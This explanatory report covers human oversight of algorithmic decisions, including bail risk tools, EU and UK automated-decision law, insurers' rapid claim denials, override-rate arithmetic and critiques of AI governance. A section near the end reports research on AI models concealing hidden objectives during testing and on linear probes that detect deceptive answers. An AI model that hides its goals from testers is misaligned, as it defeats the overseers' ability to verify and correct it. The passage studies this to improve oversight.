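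Stevenson and Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia, which introduced a risk tool in 2003 to steer low-risk offenders away from prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, when judges departed from the tool's advice, a defendant's age, marital status and job predicted more lenient sentences, while Black defendants received longer ones. This is consistent with racial bias in the overrides, though unrecorded differences could also contribute.

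Stevenson and Doleac estimated by simulation that if judges in Virginia had always followed the tool, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have been in prison, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. They had to assume that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. This assumption fails if judges know something about a person's risk that the score leaves out.

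### Why judges defer less than physicians

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had modest effects at most and that there is no evidence of over-reliance in courts. Judges often override the tools, and in Virginia the recommendations influenced them less over time. By contrast, trained physicians' accuracy fell by many points in trials with planted errors.

Some of this difference comes from what each kind of trial can measure. Without planted errors, researchers don't know which recommendations were wrong, so they could miss a judge regularly following bad ones. A small average effect could also result from helpful and harmful changes partly cancelling out.

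Algorithmic advice can have a small effect in written cases too, so the setting alone doesn't explain the difference in results. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants who read written cases about defendants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. They weren't judges, had no private information and wouldn't be held responsible for a crime, so advice can have a small effect even when those reasons for discounting it are absent.

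Expertise is a weak explanation because experienced radiologists also followed wrong suggestions. It is unclear how good judges are at this task. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found that judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as people with a predicted risk of 48%. The judges put too much weight on the current charge, so they were too lenient with high-risk people charged with minor offences and too harsh with low-risk people charged with serious ones.

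Private information is a more plausible explanation for the small effects, since the better judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study seem to have used it well. But if it were the main reason, the score should have influenced judges much more in Utah, where they heard from nobody, than in Wisconsin. Instead, agreement rose by about 6 points in both. The comparison is rough, because the courts differ in many ways and the Utah judges still had the officer's account.

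Fear of blame may well affect judges' decisions, but it can't be a general explanation for why they override the tool. It should make them harsher than the tool, since the public hears about crimes by released people and rarely about needless detention. In Utah, judges set cash bail against the recommendation ten times as often as they released someone against it. In Wisconsin, however, lenient overrides were about twice as common as harsh ones.

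The tool itself probably explains much of this. The PSA condenses facts that a judge can often find in the criminal record. The Wisconsin judge's decisions already matched 70% of the recommendations when the judge hadn't seen them, which left few decisions to change. The PSA also doesn't predict very accurately. In a review of six pretrial tools including the PSA, the tools scored a person who had a bad outcome higher than one who didn't between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge who often overrides such a tool may be giving it about the right weight.

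Judges might follow a more accurate tool more often. In simulations, using the machine learning model built by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Other comparisons of machine learning with older methods gave mixed results. To test whether accuracy affects how judges respond, researchers would have to show the same judges a weak tool and a strong one, which none of the trials has done.

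The trials may also understate the PSA's influence because the same judges decided cases with and without it. A judge who has seen hundreds of printouts may learn roughly which records lead to a recommendation of cash bail, and apply that knowledge to cases without a printout. The two groups would then look alike even if the tool had changed the judge's decisions in both. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) show that assigning each decision at random gives biased results when people adapt in this way, and found that only 51 of 274 trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with the problem. The first Wisconsin analysis tested for this kind of influence between cases and found none, though the test may have been too weak to detect it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend assigning people instead of cases, so that some judges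 would always see the score, some would never see it, and the rest would start or stop at different times.

### Language models and other legal systems

No judge in either trial received advice from a language model. Ben-Michael and colleagues asked Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, to choose between cash bail and release for each person in the Wisconsin data. It was harsher than the judge and would have imposed more unnecessary bail. But the model was given only the PSA's inputs, without the police account, and current models are far more capable. The test also didn't measure how a judge would respond to the model's advice.

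A language model could read the whole file and point to details that the PSA leaves out, such as a threat in the officer's account, which could make it more useful than a score. It would also give reasons, and a judge may find a well-written argument for detention harder to set aside than a 4 on a six-point scale. The physicians who followed wrong advice were reading text of this kind, so their results may be a better guide than the PSA trials to how judges would treat a language model. A judge could check a quoted threat against the officer's account, but that account would not help the judge check a claim that people with this kind of history usually flee.

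Nearly all the court evidence comes from the United States, and even there the Wisconsin and Utah judges set cash bail at very different rates. Courts in England and Wales usually grant bail without any payment, so a recommendation to choose either cash bail or release on a signature would have little meaning there. Another country could copy the random assignment to test its own tool, but the Utah and Wisconsin results give little basis for predicting whether its judges would become harsher or more lenient.

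## What the law asks of human reviewers and what they do in practice

The judges in Wisconsin and Utah could reject a score whenever they disagreed with it, and they often did. Many laws rely on other reviewers to do the same. These laws let an agency or company use an algorithm for serious decisions as long as a person makes the final choice, but most don't specify how much time or information that person needs.

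### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 documents: laws and bills from around the world, official guidance, and material on risk tools in US courts and child welfare. They contain three kinds of requirement:

| Requirement | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law |
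| Human discretion over the decision | 14 | A Canadian directive under which a person must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | A Washington State law on government use of facial recognition |

Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that the evidence doesn't support them. Limits on "solely" automated decisions don't cover most of the contested systems, because a person already signs off on the result. An agency can also avoid these limits by adding a person who approves everything. Letting reviewers override the system is of little use if they override the wrong outputs. The policies that call for "meaningful" input never define it, though they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the system, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Green argues that these conditions either don't improve decisions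 or are very hard to meet.

The second flaw is that having a human reviewer makes a bad system look safe. Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence in question because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. If the court doubted that COMPAS was accurate enough to do that, Green argues, it should have examined the tool more closely instead of relying on judges to correct it.

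Later evidence suggests that the first flaw is overstated. Some of the bail judges discussed earlier did better than the tool they overrode. Green also cites child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who caught many of their tool's errors. So some reviewers can oversee a tool effectively, but a law that relies on them should be based on evidence about the particular reviewers and tool.

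### Article 14 of the AI Act, duty by duty

The EU's AI Act is more detailed than most of the policies Green surveyed. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out.

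Article 14 then lists what the reviewer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. For the warehouse company's recruiter, the duties might look like this:

| The reviewer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the tool handles foreign qualifications badly, and notices if scores suddenly fall |
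| Remain aware of automation bias | Training and the approval screen remind her that she may accept rankings too readily |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "70" means a 70% chance of staying a year or a better score than 70% of applicants |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output, or not use the system at all | She can interview someone ranked 850th |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | She can halt the rejection emails after finding two swapped files |

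For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the second check disproportionate. Police could therefore be exempt, even though a false match can lead to an arrest.

The law only requires the provider to enable the reviewer to "remain aware" of automation bias, and a warning plus some training may be enough to meet that duty. Neither stopped reviewers from following bad advice in the trials described earlier.

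Article 14 also expects reviewers to be able to interpret the system's output correctly. But Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that it sets no threshold for fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computed, and no method of verifying it. Suppose the hiring tool highlights "led a team of 14" as the reason for a high score that really came from the length of the application. The recruiter would read the explanation exactly as the vendor intended and still misunderstand the output. The Act's separate duties on accuracy and transparency don't give her a way to know whether the highlighted line is the real reason.

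The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A reviewer could argue that "support" includes enough time, but neither article sets a minimum time per case.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring and many public benefits. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A high-risk system already in use on the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the warehouse company recruited in Germany, it could buy its tool in November 2027 and never have to comply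 with Article 14, as long as the design stayed much the same.

### Meaningful human involvement in EU and UK law

Data protection law already applies. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects, so the main question is whether a person really took part in the decision.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), interpreted this in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates people's credit scores and sends them to banks. A woman had asked SCHUFA for information about her score. The German court that referred the case said banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the rules wouldn't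 apply to the agency, and the bank generally couldn't explain the score because it doesn't have the information.

In the EU, a bank employee's signature therefore doesn't by itself determine whether a decision counts as automated. The court looked at how much the score determined the outcome, but it set no numerical threshold for when a lender draws "strongly" on a score. The case also involved two organisations, so it is less clear how the reasoning applies when one company both runs the tool and employs the reviewer.

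The UK rewrote its version of the rule in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, a definition fully in force since 5 February 2026. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can issue regulations on which cases count as meaningful involvement.

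The two systems differ more in what happens after a decision fails the test:

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Prohibited unless necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent | Generally allowed with safeguards |
| Sensitive data, such as health or religion | Further restrictions | Allowed only with explicit consent, or under a contract or law plus a substantial public interest |
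| Safeguards | At least the right to human intervention, to give one's view and to contest the decision, where the basis is a contract or consent | Information about the decision, and ways to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it |

Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the UK regulator, which describes the change in UK law as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". If the warehouse company's recruiter approved every proposal without looking, the process could be unlawful in the EU but would usually be lawful in the UK, provided rejected applicants could challenge the result. But if the tool had lowered a score because a cover letter mentioned surgery, the decision would rest partly on health data, and the stricter UK rule would apply.

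The EU rule may also change, because the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital law. But a compromise text circulating among member states in March appeared to drop the amendment, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, the ICO (2026), consulted on new guidance until 29 May. The draft, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making), says that a reviewer should:

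- assess the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision. Occasional spot checks don't count, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count either. The organisation should keep a record of how the reviewer took part. The Dutch regulator issued similar guidance in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that the guidance requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs.

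British intelligence services face a much looser test. The 2025 Act treats their decisions as automated only if the process gives no one an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the result. A decision would therefore not count as automated if an official could have intervened but never looked at it.

Employers don't always meet even the ordinary test. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers and found that many were probably making solely automated recruitment decisions. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

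### Insurance claims, job centres and coding agents

The clearest record of time per case comes from the US health insurer Cigna. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) obtained internal documents about its PxDx software for ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. The software flagged claims in which the treatment didn't match a diagnosis on the company's list, and a doctor then signed the denials. Over two months in 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

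At 1.2 seconds each, the doctors spent about 100 hours reviewing all 300,000 claims. Three minutes each would have taken 15,000 hours. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the speed is strong evidence that the doctors weren't reviewing cases individually. It doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong, since a simple mismatch between codes can be a good reason to refuse payment. Cigna replied that PxDx is a sorting tool and not AI, that it speeds up payment, and that it is used only after patients have been treated.

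Managers can also limit a reviewer's discretion without changing the approval screen. Ross and Herman (2023) reported in STAT's *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* that a UnitedHealth subsidiary told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth said the tool was a guide and did not make coverage decisions. Under the ICO's criteria, an employee who could lose her job for departing from the prediction would have little real authority to override it.

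A lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. Even if that is correct, the error rate for all denials could be much lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

In 2014, Polish job centres began using a scored questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that clerks did so in 0.58% of cases.

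Police sometimes trust a system far more than its accuracy justifies. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which officers judged matches correct three times as often as the matches actually were.

Software developers now review AI agents' actions in much the same way. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission by default before actions such as running certain commands. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also from Anthropic, found that new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving every action to watching for trouble, which would look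 like less oversight if only approvals were counted.

### What an override rate can show

A careful reviewer of a good tool will agree with it nearly all the time, so 93% approval, or one change in 170 cases, does not prove that people approve without thinking. Some regulators nevertheless encourage that conclusion. Green cites official guidance under which decisions may count as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the system too often.

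Suppose a tool produces 5,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and two reviewers each override 100:

| | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Override rate | Errors left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 90 | 10 | 2% | 20 |
| Reviewer who overrides at random | 2 | 98 | 2% | 196 |

Both reviewers have an override rate of 2%, but the first removes most of the errors while the second nearly doubles them. A rule requiring more overrides would be easy for the second reviewer to meet and would push the first to overturn correct outputs.

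The override rate becomes more informative when someone also knows how often the tool is wrong. If $r$ is the override rate and $p$ the tool's accuracy, the share of errors that the reviewer catches, $h$, can be no higher than

$$h \le \frac{r}{1-p}$$

because even if every override hit an error, there would be only $r$ of them to go round. If 5% of the Polish categories were wrong, clerks who changed 0.58% of them caught at most 12% of the errors. If only 0.5% were wrong, they could have caught them all. The same goes for coding agents. If one permission request in 1,000 was dangerous, users who rejected 7% could have stopped every dangerous action or none of them.

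Reviewers can also agree with a system because they independently reached the same conclusion, as was mostly the case in Dane County. To distinguish careful approval from automatic approval, an organisation can check whether reviewers opened the file before approving, plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them, or re-examine a sample of decisions.

### 5,000 outputs a week

Careful review takes a lot of time. Reviewing 5,000 outputs a week at three minutes each takes 250 hours. If each reviewer can concentrate on files for 30 hours a week, the organisation needs nine reviewers. Three minutes is not long to read a CV and cover letter and check an AI assessment.

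An organisation that can't afford nine reviewers might check a random 5%, which takes 12.5 hours. Here is what would happen if the reviewer recognised every error in the sample:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors per week | Errors in the sample, on average | Chance that the sample contains none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 500 | 25 | Close to zero |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.25 | 77% |
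| 1 in 5,000 | 1 | 0.05 | 95% |

Reviewing a 5% sample is a good way to discover that a tool is wrong one time in ten, but it is slow to reveal rarer errors. When one output in 1,000 is wrong, the first error appears in the sample after more than four weeks on average, and by then the tool has produced about 22 wrong outputs. A reviewer who catches only half of the errors she sees would need more than eight weeks. A week with no errors in the sample offers little reassurance, because that result is statistically consistent with up to about 60 errors among the 5,000 outputs.

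In every row, 95% of the errors take effect without anyone looking at them. Sampling measures the tool's quality but protects only the people whose cases are in the sample. This supports the ICO's view that spot checks don't count as human involvement in the decisions that weren't checked.

Choosing which outputs to check works better if the organisation knows where errors do most harm. The warehouse company could review all 800 proposed rejections and accept the 200 proposed interviews without review, since a mistake there leads only to an unnecessary interview. At three minutes each, reviewing the rejections would take 40 hours. The recruiter currently spends ninety seconds on each of the 1,000 files, or 25 hours in total, so the company would have to give her another two days.

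### Maven and the school in Minab

Reviewers in military targeting face the same pressure. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

Press reports that cite US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by November 26. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei,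 said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have spent longer on each one. Fifty teams working in parallel would have had 72 minutes per target, and planners may have examined some targets long before the war. The public record doesn't include the number of reviewers, the time they spent or what they saw on their screens.

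The explanations in the press would also call for different remedies. If the file described the school as a military building, a careful officer checking the proposal against it would have approved the strike. More time would have helped only if it led someone to look for newer information. If someone warned of the danger and commanders went ahead, human review worked up to that point and the failure came later. If officers accepted an output that the file contradicted, that would be ordinary over-reliance. More than one of these may be true. Without the inquiry's findings, the strike can't serve as evidence that AI chose the wrong target or that human approval failed.

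### Accountability, appeal and dignity

Lawmakers have reasons to require a human decision even where it doesn't improve accuracy. When a judge jails someone or an agency cuts off a benefit, the person affected can expect someone to answer for it. Unlike software, a named official can explain the decision to a court and lose her job over it.

Human reviewers are also needed for appeals. The woman ranked 212th may have evidence that the application form had no room for, and she needs someone who can listen to it and change the result. Both EU and UK law provide for human intervention after many automated decisions. But Green points out that the person harmed must ask for a review, and many people don't know they can. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal its PxDx denials.

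The argument from dignity is that people shouldn't have their lives decided by a process that can't consider them as individuals. Green cites the philosophical argument that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision depends on ethics and context, and studies in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. This could justify having a reviewer who makes decisions slightly less accurate, but not a 1.2-second approval, in which nobody considers the individual.

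A serious weakness of the accountability argument is that the person who signs often controls very little. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match, the first known arrest of its kind in the United States. According to Green, all three companies behind the system blamed officers' use of it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

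The officers made mistakes, but other people bought the system and decided to use it in a city with a large Black population, despite evidence that such technology was less accurate on Black faces. The chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a position like the officers' a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. The human operator takes the blame, which protects the people who designed and bought the system.

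Human review also lets an agency credit an algorithm for good decisions and blame staff for bad ones. Austria's public employment service used an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers should get, and praised it as objective and precise. When critics pointed out the algorithm's limitations, the service said the result was only a "second opinion" for staff to review.

### Green's proposal to justify a system before adoption

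Green wants to put responsibility on the people who choose the system. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to publish a written justification and get it approved. Some uses would be banned outright, and Green puts police facial recognition among them. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that task:

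| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests running experiments first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use the tool, and continuing to monitor it after adoption. The public or an elected body would then review the report. One model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

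This would have led Detroit's council to debate a 96% error rate before the police used the system, instead of asking afterwards whether a detective had been careful enough. Under a 2024 settlement announced by the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented the arrested man, Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition match. That rule also binds the institution, so it doesn't depend on each officer's scepticism.

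The proposal has drawbacks. Small agencies may be unable to run experiments, and a delay does harm if the algorithm is better than the staff it would assist. An agency that wants a tool also has a reason to choose a test that makes the tool look good, much as employers in New York can avoid a bias audit by deciding that their tool isn't covered. Laboratory results also may not hold in a busy office.

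Some of these problems have practical answers. A national body could test a tool once for many small agencies, and an agency could try it in a few randomly chosen offices before deciding whether to expand its use. Many customers already won't buy a tool until the vendor shows that it works. Green's proposal would also require vendors to show that caseworkers with heavy workloads and tight deadlines can tell when the tool fails.

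## The criticism that frameworks ignore the epistemic status of outputs

Green proposes that agencies justify a system before adopting it. Other critics focus on individual outputs. They argue that a company can follow every rule described so far and still reject someone because of an AI-written sentence that no evidence supports.

### The argument in three steps

1. An output restriction governs what a system may say, a bias audit governs how its outputs fall across groups, and human approval governs who signs.
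2. None of the three requires anyone to record what supports an output.
3. A decision can therefore satisfy all three and still rest on an unfounded claim.

This could happen to the woman ranked 212th by the warehouse company's tool. Suppose the invented study by Hallam and Pryce, about retail supervisors adapting slowly to shift work, cost her the few points she needed to make the top 200. Neither the filter nor the audit would catch it, and the recruiter would see what looks like published research and sign off.

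The first step understates what a reviewer can do. The recruiter can look up the study, and a careful one might. But the approval requirement doesn't oblige her to, and her signature doesn't show whether she did.

The second step has an exception in US employment law, where a low impact ratio requires the employer to produce evidence of validity. An employer whose tool has a good ratio has no such duty, even if the tool works no better than random selection. The evidence also concerns the tool as a whole, so an employer could validate the ranking without anyone noticing the invented study.

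The third step follows from the first two, but it shows only that such decisions are possible. Evidence from legal research suggests that unsupported claims are common enough to matter. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) describes a 2025 evaluation of three commercial tools that answer legal questions with citations. Between 17% and 33% of the tools' answers contained an invented source or a real source that didn't support the claim. Newer versions may do better. Misused real sources are harder to catch than invented ones, because a recruiter who found that Hallam and Pryce had written a paper would probably not check whether it supported the claim.

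Even if all three steps hold, it doesn't follow that governance frameworks ignore what supports an output. Frameworks contain more than these three instruments.

### Answers that take the place of judgement

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) makes the broadest version of the criticism. A search engine returns documents for the user to compare, while a language model searches, selects and explains in a single answer, so the user can skip the comparison. The paper calls the result "Epistemia", a condition in which plausible wording replaces weighing the evidence.

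These critics think most discussion of governance is about keeping outputs safe and acceptable. They want rules on where an output may replace human judgement. They also want disclosures that show the user whether a claim is supported or conjectural, whether the system checked its sources, and whether it could have declined to answer. Disclosing only that a company used AI would not be enough.

They base this on a strong theory that language models complete patterns of text without causal models of the world or any ability to monitor their own uncertainty. They say scale doesn't change this. That theory has held up poorly. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) point out in *TheoPhysEval* that AI agents have since solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem.

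Quattrociocchi and colleagues would reply that Epistemia doesn't depend on error rates and persists even when the answers are right. If so, the objection seems to apply to pocket calculators too. A calculator has no beliefs and hardly anyone redoes its sums, yet people may rely on it because others have established what it does reliably.

The practical recommendation doesn't depend on the theory of what happens inside the model. A recruiter who reads a finished assessment sees less of the evidence than one who reads the application, and it helps her to know which sentences came from the application.

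### Open-ended text in policing

Relins and Birks argue that developers of a narrow tool, such as one that matches faces, have to define the task and collect correct answers before they can build it. That work also lets others measure the tool's accuracy and compare its errors across groups. But a police force can put a general-purpose model to a new use by writing a prompt, without doing any of that work.

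Relins and Birks then go through the usual safeguards. Accuracy is hard to define for a written analysis, because it can mislead by omission even if every sentence is true. A bias audit can count how many people a tool flags, but it will miss the model calling one group's behaviour "aggressive" and another's "distressed". They also cite research in which models passed direct tests of bias but still associated race with crime in indirect ones.

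The critics object that a human approver can find an error in an AI's analysis only if she already knows the right analysis or works it out herself. If she works it out, the AI has saved her no work, and if she can't, she isn't really checking.

The dilemma is too strict, since checking a claim often takes much less time than producing it. A recruiter could look up three citations in five minutes, although writing the assessment would have taken her half an hour. But to find an omission, such as a summary leaving out the applicant's best reference, she has to read the file. Relins and Birks are therefore closer to being right about summaries than about claims with sources.

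Researchers can also score open-ended text, as they did with the physicians' reasoning in Pakistan and the chatbots' answers about voting. In each case, someone first chose a narrow task and wrote down what a good answer would contain. This is hard to do for every use, because a police force that has tested a model on burglary reports has learned little about how it summarises a domestic abuse interview.

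The force also cannot easily limit the work to important uses. Relins and Birks give the example of an incident summary that seems like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety.

They recommend that police use narrow tools where these are sufficient, and pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have developed and applied tests for specific police tasks. They would count any system as general-purpose if a language model performs even one step in it. The warehouse company's product would count, although the vendor sells it as a hiring tool. During a pause, officers would lose the time that the software might save, and they would lose more if the tests take years. Trials on old cases could continue, because the proposal covers only operational use.

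### Claims that passing a test can't support

Seth and Sankarapu make a narrower criticism in a May 2026 position paper. They argue that some newer laws on the most capable models call for evidence that a model lacks certain dangerous properties, such as a hidden objective. A model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model with no hidden objective.

A short calculation shows why more tests of the same kind don't help. Let $q$ be the probability, before testing, that a model has a hidden objective. Let $a$ be the chance that such a model passes the test, and $b$ the chance that a harmless model passes. After a pass, the probability is

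$$\frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)b}$$

If the first model hides its objective perfectly, $a$ equals $b$ and the result is $q$. A regulator who began with a 10% suspicion should still be at 10% after a thousand passes.

Seth and Sankarapu also want evidence from inside the model. One source is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. They cite a study in which such probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and raised false alarms on 1% of honest ones. If a probe detected hidden objectives equally well, $a$ would be at most 0.05 and $b$ would be 0.99, and a clean result would lower the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to about 0.6%. But the study tested probes on deceptive answers in prepared scenarios, which is a different task from detecting hidden objectives. Independent testers also rarely get the access that probes require, and Seth and Sankarapu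 say that methods for reading a model's internals are not yet mature enough to close the gap.

Little of this applies to ordinary hiring tools. Seth and Sankarapu accept that testing outputs is enough to check specified limits on bias or robustness, and to show that a model can do something. Relins and Birks seem to contradict this, but they are discussing a different kind of bias. An auditor can verify that a tool selects men and women at similar rates, but would find it much harder to test the tone of 1,000 written assessments.

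### Epistemic duties that already exist

The main reply to all three versions of the criticism is that existing frameworks do contain duties about accuracy and evidence. Most of these duties concern a system's average performance.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy and, when appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups. These duties were postponed along with Article 14 and apply to hiring tools from December 2027.

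The warehouse company's vendor would then have to disclose something like the 24% error rate of its predictions about who stays for a year. That would help the recruiter decide how much weight to give such predictions, but she wouldn't learn from it that Hallam and Pryce don't exist. Article 86 addresses individual decisions more directly. It gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. But the company could truthfully explain that it expected the applicant to adapt slowly to shift work, even though that expectation had no basis.

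The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The 2023 text makes "valid and reliable" the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. A 2024 supplement on generative AI lists "confabulation", meaning false content stated with confidence, as a risk. It suggests, but does not require, that organisations verify the sources and citations in outputs, both before deployment and during monitoring. This check would expose the invented study, provided that her assessment was among those the company examined.

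Banks have faced stricter expectations for longer. Guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011 called for people independent of a model's developers to validate it by examining its theory and data, monitoring it in use and comparing its predictions with what happened. A hiring tool held to that standard would need evidence that the people it ranked highly became better supervisors, which New York's audit law doesn't require. But the guidance defined a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates, such as credit scores, so it is poorly suited to written assessments.

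US lenders must also give the applicant a notice with specific reasons each time they refuse credit. *Upholding Epistemic Agency* (Jülich, 2026) cites these notices as a precedent for AI systems that explain why they can't answer. The lender has to name the factors it actually used, but it doesn't have to show the applicant that those factors predict repayment.

The proposal closest to what the critics want is draft Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence, which the US federal courts' rules committee published for public comment in August 2025. It covers output that a party offers without an expert witness, if the same statement from a person would count as expert testimony. A judge could admit such output only if it met the existing standard for experts, which requires sufficient facts or data, reliable methods, and a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case. The last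 condition applies to the particular output, so a good average error rate would not satisfy it. The rule could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

A court is well placed to apply such a test because it has time for a hearing and the opposing lawyer has reason to attack weak evidence. The warehouse company has only ninety seconds per file, and nobody argues for the applicant.

### Average accuracy and one applicant

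An average error rate says less about a single person than it seems to. The assessment gave the woman at rank 212 a 70% chance of staying for at least a year. Suppose the vendor tested such predictions on 1,000 earlier hires:

| Background of earlier hires | Number | Wrong predictions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse work | 800 | 144 | 18% |
| Retail | 200 | 96 | 48% |
| All | 1,000 | 240 | 24% |

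The vendor can truthfully report an error rate of 24%, but the applicant comes from retail, and the predictions for people like her are barely better than chance.

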